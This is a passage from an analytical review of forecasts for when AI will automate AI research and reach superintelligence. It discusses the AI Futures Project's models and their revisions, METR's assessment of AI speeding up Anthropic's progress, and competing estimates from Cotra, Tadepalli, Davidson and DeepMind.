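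The group still defends faster-than-exponential growth, and now thinks it should have given it a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a purely exponential trend never reaches. This is good evidence about where the curve ends, but much weaker evidence about when it starts to bend, which the forecast date depends on.

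Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched neither the recorded time horizons nor plausible past speed-ups from AI. The group traced most of the mismatch to a bug. AI's speed-up of research progress was supposed to grow gradually, from 1.1 times in 2025 to 8.5 times when an SC arrived. At the halfway point, the intended formula gave 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median date about nine months later.

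The corrections, along with fixes for errors found by another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few improvements by the group itself, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The new median was well inside Lifland's original 80% interval for this model, and 30% is still high enough to take seriously. But the interval was too narrow, because a simulation's results can't include the uncertainty from bugs in its own code, and more runs would not have revealed the problem.

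The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. Titotal advised against basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed about robust plans but replied that people cannot choose one without at least rough probabilities. For example, someone considering law school would decide differently if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving before they graduated than if it were equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years. Lifland's reply justifies making an estimate, but not giving much weight to the difference between 2027 and 2029.

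### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which covers timelines and takeoff in one simulation. It uses the same equations throughout, but different parts of them matter at each stage.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The forecaster extends METR's trend to the time horizon an AC would need, which gives the effective compute required. The simulation then calculates when a leading company will have that much compute. Progress may slow as investment, chip production and recruitment reach their limits, and may speed up as AI writes more of the code.

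The second stage runs from an AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also matches the best people in research taste. Faster coding helps less and less during this stage because the company can write experiments faster than its chips can run them, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage is therefore short if AI already has good taste when an AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly.

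In the third stage, AI does all the research. If its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the last, even with no more chips and no better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. The test for it has the same form as the test for r in the previous section, with taste replacing the number of AI researchers. Lifland's median inputs correspond to an r of about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before.

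The results vary widely between runs. With Lifland's inputs, doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last. Many of the other runs still reach superintelligence because the company keeps adding chips.

The AI Futures Project states that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

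| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its growth | METR's measurements, with a judgement about which years to use |
| Future growth in chips and staff | Recent growth, with a judgement about when it slows |
| Time horizon an AC needs | Judgement; Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or 100 years necessary |
| Whether later doublings get easier | Mostly theoretical argument and intuition |
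| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Step from research skill to all cognitive tasks | A very rough conversion |

The inputs with the least data behind them can have very large effects. For example, Kokotajlo's inputs give a date of about 2029 for an AC if the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and 2034 if it grows exponentially. The exponential version gives 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months.

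### How the authors adjust the model's output

The authors publish both the model's results with their inputs and their overall beliefs. The table compares the two for Lifland in December 2025.

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of an AC | By late 2030 | By mid-2032 |
| 90% chance of an AC | By 2062 | By 2085 |
| ASI within one year of an AC | 26% | 30% |
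| ASI within three years of an AC | 43% | 60% |
| Median time from AC to ASI | About 5 years | About 2 years |

Lifland moved the AC to a later date. He also made the takeoff faster, because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips or speeds up the whole economy. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

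These adjustments partly cancel out in the date for AGI, so comparing only the AGI dates would understate how much Lifland disagreed with the simulation. In January 2026 Lifland's median for an AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's version of AGI, was about 1.5 years earlier. Lifland's medians for the two milestones were therefore about three years closer together than the model's.

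Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 for an AC but widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His median time from AC to ASI was about 18 months, again shorter than the model's. He considered the model the best available for an intelligence explosion but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines, because so few people had studied takeoff.

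Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, published a first forecast in August 2026 with unusually explicit adjustments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives and explains the resulting dates. Halstead thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. To allow for automated chip production, Halstead also capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each run, choosing with equal probability among caps of two, five and ten years and no limit.

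That last rule alone determines much of the takeoff forecast. Three of the four options are ten years or less, so whatever the equations produce, at least 75% of the runs must reach TED-AI within ten years of an AC, and at least half must reach it within five. The rule is reasonable because the model omits something important, but it means that the probability of a long takeoff mostly reflects Halstead's opinion.

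### A model with 8 inputs instead of 33

Thomas Kwa of METR thought that the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to the time horizon. Changing only how quickly later doublings get easier could move the date of an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. Kwa spent about 15 hours building an alternative with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes this alternative.

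Kwa's model follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f. It treats those tasks as taking almost no time, so people can concentrate on the rest:

Speed-up of research labour = 1 / (1 − f)

When AI does half the tasks, labour is twice as productive, and when it does 99% of them, labour is 100 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so progress speeds up far less. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times as much labour makes research less than three times as fast. Growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does.

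The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve of unknown steepness. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which implies that going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. If effective compute grew about 13-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for early 2026, the increase from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The wide range in compute therefore adds only about five years of uncertainty to the date.

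The median prediction in Kwa's note is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, although another passage gives mid-2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date. In most simulation runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

Kwa chose cautious assumptions. AI never automates all research, and the model does not use the time horizon or treat research taste separately. Its date for automating 99% of AI research is still only about two years later than the late 2030 that the AI Futures Model gave for an AC with Lifland's inputs, even though 99% of AI research is a harder milestone than coding alone. Removing most of the detail, including the assumption that can move an AC by 21 years, did not change the timeline much.

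This is modest evidence that dates in the early 2030s do not depend on one questionable curve. It would be stronger if the two models were independent, but Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, approximated its forecast of computing power after 2030, and took many other values from existing models and conversations with people in the field. If these sources all overestimate how quickly chip supplies will grow or algorithms will improve, both dates will be too early.

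The models differ much more about takeoff. Kwa's model cannot produce accelerating growth unless its inputs grow faster than exponentially, so the chance of a taste-only singularity is zero, compared with 38% in the AI Futures Model. The zero comes from an assumption Kwa made to be cautious, and Kwa does not present the model as a takeoff forecast. Running more simulations of each model would not bring the two probabilities closer together. To include this kind of structural uncertainty in a forecast, someone has to decide how much weight to give each model.

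Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A few variations on one model can't justify a claim that broad. The exception for stalled progress also covers much of what forecasters disagree about, including whether the supply of chips, staff and new methods will keep growing past 2030.

### How the forecasts moved from April 2025 to August 2026

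The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians. The coding milestone for the April 2025 forecasts is a superhuman coder (SC). From December on, it is the somewhat easier automated coder (AC). AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Coding: Kokotajlo | Coding: Lifland | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
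| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 | First forecasts with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model and evidence that AI can slow programmers down (Lifland); a discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo); early results from the new model (Lifland) |
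| December 2025–January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Completion of the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; a lower requirement for an AC (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – | New estimates based on coding speed and revenue |

Forecasts moved later in 2025 largely because of changes to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the faster-than-exponential version of the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC), and the new model gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before an SC arrives. Modeling slower growth in chips and staff added about one year, and accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments added about another. Updated inputs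 added the remaining year, of which about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

New evidence mattered more in 2026. In its April update, the AI Futures Project cited faster progress in coding agents and the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code, which reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research even sooner.

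By August, the group wanted to rely less on the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In Kokotajlo's simple version, AI makes coding twice as fast today, an AC would make it 20 times as fast, and the extra speed, meaning the multiple minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of four times. Starting from 1.2 would give May 2029, and starting from four would give September 2027.

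The August version also includes the time needed to train a new model before an algorithmic improvement can help with further research. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, which fits Toby Ord's argument about how long each turn of the loop takes.

### Whether the medians moved too much

An 80% interval describes when an AC might arrive, but does not directly limit how far the median should move in a year. One way to check how much a forecast has changed is to follow the probability it gives for arrival by a fixed date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of an AC by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2029. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, his forecast implied about a 22% chance by November 2027. By August 2026, he had raised the chance of an AC by November 2027 to 50%.

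That is a large change in eight months, but good forecasters make such changes fairly often. If a forecaster is well calibrated, half of the events that reach a 50% probability happen. So if 22% of a set of events happen, up to 44% of the set can reach 50% at some point. Kokotajlo's revision is therefore not evidence that he was overconfident in December.

The change in 2025 is harder to excuse, at least for the model. The new version gave only a 9% chance that an SC would arrive by the old time-horizon model's median date, which by definition had a 50% chance in the old version. This fall took about eight months and little of it came from new evidence, whereas a fall of that size would be unremarkable over the whole life of a forecast, as deadlines approach and evidence builds up. The old simulation varied its inputs, but it had no runs in which research got harder in the way the group later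 thought it should.

The forecasters' overall judgements held up better. In April 2025 Lifland put the SC in 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the model's preferred version, because Lifland distrusted the model. Lifland's median for the coding milestone then moved to 2032 and back to 2030, well inside the original interval of 2026 to after 2050. This is one case, but it supports widening a simulated interval by hand, especially for a new model.

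Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five consecutive moves to an earlier date suggest that Lifland adjusted too little each time, because a forecaster who has fully accounted for the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. The pattern ended when the median later moved to 2035 and then back towards 2033.

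In August 2026 the authors' intervals differed even more than their medians.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval is just over three years long and Lifland's is 43 years, although both use the same equations and have seen much the same evidence. Kokotajlo gives almost a 90% chance that an AC will arrive before Lifland's median date. He became slightly more confident in August because the three methods of estimating when an AC will arrive agreed. When a reader pointed out that the two forecasts were not getting closer, Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

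Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement should be easier to settle than most in this field. Both forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that no AC will exist by April 2030, and Lifland gives almost 50%. If the assumption holds and no AC exists by then, the result would favour Lifland's forecast by a factor of nearly five.

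## Observing whether AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasts of takeoff depend on how much AI already helps build its successors. From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure this inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Five days after METR published this, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. Outsiders can check only part of METR's argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

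### What METR examined

METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also supplied measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

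METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, but it learned when each one became available to most employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers this some of the most useful information in the assessment. Outsiders usually learn about a model when the company releases it. By then, employees may have been using it for months to build the next one.

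Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. METR is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it studies. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

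Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. The redactions cover intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

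### How much faster progress has become

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
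|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmark scores can establish.

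METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its recent pace look more exceptional than it is. This fits Todd's suggestion that the company had been behind and caught up.

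The unreleased models are evidence for a lasting change in pace. A single jump at Mythos, followed by about the same pace as before, could explain the data from public models alone. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress was already fast during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This faster trend began in early 2024, at about the start of METR's comparison period. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace has doubled on top of that acceleration.

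Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

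METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the increase. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

The interviews offer some support for both views. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, and the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations is partly redacted.

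So far, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

The AI Futures Project translated METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. One way to reach this figure is to raise the doubling in overall progress to the power 0.8, which gives about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 2.4 if it is three times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which would fit the low end of METR's range.

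The share due to AI also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the difference. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

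### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute, their product, grows 16-fold. A company that doubles its pace makes two years of progress in one, so its effective compute grows 256-fold in a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 64, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as normal. Cotra gives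 a wider range of two to three times, because the total speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next comes research labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate of discovery. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

Speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

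If experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, effective labour must be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to offset this. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but the company does not hire any faster, so AI must supply a growing amount of extra labour to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the required speed-up is about tenfold.

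| Quantity | Required speed-up | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | 2 times | METR's estimate is correct, and AI caused nearly all of the acceleration |
| Algorithms | 2–3 times | Training compute grew no faster than before and had supplied up to half of progress |
| Research labour at first | 4–9 times | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stayed on trend |
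| Research labour now | About 10 times | Ideas are getting harder to find, and hiring has not sped up |

A tenfold speed-up here means every researcher does ten days of work each day. This would help much more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would duplicate each other's work and need coordinating.

The answer depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labour. If that weight were one-third instead of one-half, as in one version of Ho and Whitfill's model, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would take eight times as much labour, and tripling it would take 27 times as much. With a weight of two-thirds, doubling would take 2.8 times as much labour and tripling 5.2 times.

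Cotra points out that a tenfold speed-up is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its May survey on AI use, METR (2026) noted that participants in its early-2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they had that result in mind.

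*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises an economist's objection about experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. In Cotra's formula, labour and experiment compute must together supply a factor of nine for algorithms to improve three times as fast. If experiment compute is at twice its usual trend, labour has to supply a factor of only 4.5. Tadepalli also cites a model of Greenblatt's in which doubling experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

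Anthropic would have had good reason to increase experiment compute, because each experiment is worth more when researchers are more productive. Tadepalli therefore expects experiment compute to account for roughly as much of the acceleration as AI's direct help. One could fairly defend METR's 80% by arguing that AI still caused the extra progress indirectly if it was the reason for running more experiments. But that argument does not support the case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, where companies could not keep adding experiment compute.

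Tadepalli also doubts that anyone's work has become seven times as fast. That figure comes from his own earlier analysis, which had largely agreed with METR. He calculates that with such a speed-up, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up the leading AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

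He thinks the true figure is higher, which is plausible because OpenAI's question leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's staff may benefit more from their models. But the self-reports give 12 or 1.3 depending on how the question is asked, so they cannot confirm Cotra's tenfold estimate, even though 12 is close to it.

Tadepalli finds further evidence in Google DeepMind, whose new models are competitive again even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance now decided which company led, DeepMind should have kept falling behind. But chips, data and staff also affect a company's position, so DeepMind's recovery is weak evidence about how much AI contributes at Anthropic.

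### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

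All of the group's forecasters now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved much further, since his August median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than a SAR, was January 2030.

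The group used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
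| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty in its inputs. The ECI method gives December if the staff's self-reports are accurate, and July if AI had provided no meaningful speed-up until a year ago. Most of the simple methods leave out any speed-up from further automation, which could make their dates too late. Exaggerated self-reports would make some of the dates too early.

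The dates are close together, but most of the methods depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's figures about itself, or both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research that AI performs. Todd independently extrapolated the company's data to a similar date, projecting that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If Anthropic has measured automation badly, or is unlike other companies, all these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

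The group got the February 2027 date by running its existing simulation and keeping only the runs that matched METR's findings. The invented example below shows this filtering with five runs.

| Run | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2035 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2031 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2029 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.7 | Early 2027 |
| E | 1.2 | 1.7 | Late 2027 |

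Before filtering, the median date is 2029. Only runs D and E have a speed-up of 1.7 in November, so filtering on that figure leaves dates in 2027. If the forecaster also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May, only run E remains. Its speed-up grew more gradually than run D's, and its SAR arrives later. The real model's predicted dates also moved later when the group added the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026.

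Filtering works well when many of a simulation's runs match the observation. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's runs had a speed-up of 1.7 or more, so the new forecast depends on what the model does in unusual cases. Those runs may have reached 1.7 for reasons that don't apply in the real world, such as an improbable combination of inputs. The group is also unsure why its model was wrong, and calls its analysis of possible explanations highly preliminary.

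A strict filter also treats the observation as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by a much lower figure. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the true speed-up is 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is 1.2. If METR was four times as likely to publish its result with a true speed-up of 1.7 as with 1.2, the chance of 1.7 rises to only 14%. A forecaster who starts at 30% would end at 63%. The group's surprise is a reason to think that 4% was too low, so its large revision may be right. But to revise this way, the group has to distrust the old model's probabilities while continuing to use its equations.

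Others moved their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their minds sharply after the METR assessment should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress.

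### Whether AI has the research skill these dates require

The filtered model's early date depends on how good AI is at research now. In the typical run that survives filtering, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

METR's finding about model training is mild evidence against AI having the taste of an average researcher, because an AI with that taste might contribute more on its own than METR observed. But taste is only one of the skills needed, and an average researcher may not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training either.

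When Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. That work differs from training AI models, so the result is only weak evidence about Claude's performance at Anthropic. But a company that relied on AI alone to do its research would need it to find new ideas, run efficient experiments and judge the results.

Any skill that AI lacks also limits how much it can speed up researchers. Kwa's formula gives Cotra's tenfold figure only when AI does 90% of the work. If ideas and judgement take up a quarter of a researcher's time and AI cannot help with them, the speed-up cannot exceed fourfold, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

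### What a doubling implies about an intelligence explosion

AI could automate research soon without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence for earlier automation, because AI already helps more and is improving faster than he expected. He considers them only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

Davidson divides the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

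He changed his view most on how much research labour an increase in capability provides. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress on the index in one year, and the amount of research labour seems to have grown much more than he would have expected from that progress.

Davidson changed his view only slightly on how far extra labour increases total effort. Some economists argue that more labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of that view. In the 12 November version of his post, he wrote that the result ruled out strong bottlenecks, but six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme ones. The weaker wording is justified because experiment compute may have grown faster, as Tadepalli suspects.

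A bottleneck could also appear later. Computing power might limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace would not reveal that limit. Some algorithms may work only in larger models, and researchers would then need more training compute to discover their benefits. METR found no clear bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

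Davidson became a little more optimistic about how much capability each unit of research effort produces. If some of the acceleration in late 2025 came from discoveries that made progress easier, research effort was more productive than he had thought. Unless other inputs, such as staff or experiment compute, grew unusually fast, someone who accepts that progress doubled but denies that AI supplied much labour should also conclude that each unit of effort achieves more, which strengthens the feedback loop too.

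The public evidence doesn't separate the three stages well. Cotra's figure for labour depends on an assumption about how much experiments limit progress. If they limit it more, labour must have grown more to produce the same doubling, which implies a stronger first stage but a weaker second one. Regular figures on experiment compute would help, and Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates compute. However, during METR's assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

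Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen, and is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project is. In his first version, he estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if it didn't keep accelerating, and he doubted that society could handle that.

Tadepalli gives another reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence in 2027. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but TED-AI must also match top experts in law, medicine and every other intellectual field. The AI Futures Model treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as one more research problem that automated researchers would solve quickly. Many people with long timelines expect progress to slow at this point because AI may need data from other fields that it cannot generate itself. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the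 question.

This step has a large effect on the revised forecast. TED-AI can arrive before 2028 only if a SAR arrives first or at the same time. If a SAR were certain to arrive in 2027, a forecaster who gives TED-AI a 50% chance would have to think the SAR had a 50% chance of leading to it before the year ended. If a SAR has only a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, the required chance is 71%. Someone who expects progress in other fields to take several more years could accept all of METR's findings and still give TED-AI in 2027 a very low probability.

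## Mapping several pathways beyond human level

The AI Futures Model and METR's assessment of Anthropic both concern one route to superintelligence, in which AI takes over AI research. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* considers that route and three others. Genewein and colleagues first published it in June 2026, and this section describes the third version, dated 11 November 2026. The paper examines how AI could get from the level of a median person to outperforming large groups of experts. It lists pathways and obstacles and sets out a research agenda, instead of giving dates.

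### A scale that continues above human level

Most tests compare AI with people, so they become less useful once AI is far ahead. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a theoretical scale that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the document's authors, proposed in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score combines an AI's performance on every task that a computer program could describe, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

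Score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected reward

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A 10-bit task therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit task.

AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable world as a hypothesis and treats simpler worlds as more likely. It updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for small gains. AIXI is the best agent only on average, so a specialised system could beat it at a particular task. This upper bound is far above human level, but it doesn't show how close real systems can get, or when.

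AI's practical advantages are another reason to expect it to pass the human level. People can copy a program with everything it has learned, run it faster on better chips, and share one copy's experience with the others. These advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways that could use them.

| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty | Can anyone forecast it yet? |
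|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data, more computing power | How much ability extra scale brings | Partly, from past trends |
| New paradigms | Different designs or ways of learning | Which breakthroughs will come, and what they will require | Hardly at all |
| Collectives | Many AGIs working as an organisation or a market | How a group's ability grows with its size | Not yet, but experiments are possible |
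| Recursive improvement | AI helps to build better AI, which helps more | Whether the gains build up or fade out | Not reliably, because there is no precedent |

The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. Cheaper chips, for example, would allow larger models, more agents and more experiments.

### Larger models and new paradigms

The main evidence for scaling is that AI performance has improved along fairly regular curves as models, data and computing power grew, although some of these curves have broken down. Scaling is the only pathway with a historical record that forecasters can extend, but that record covers benchmark scores and similar measures, and nobody knows how they translate into entirely new abilities.

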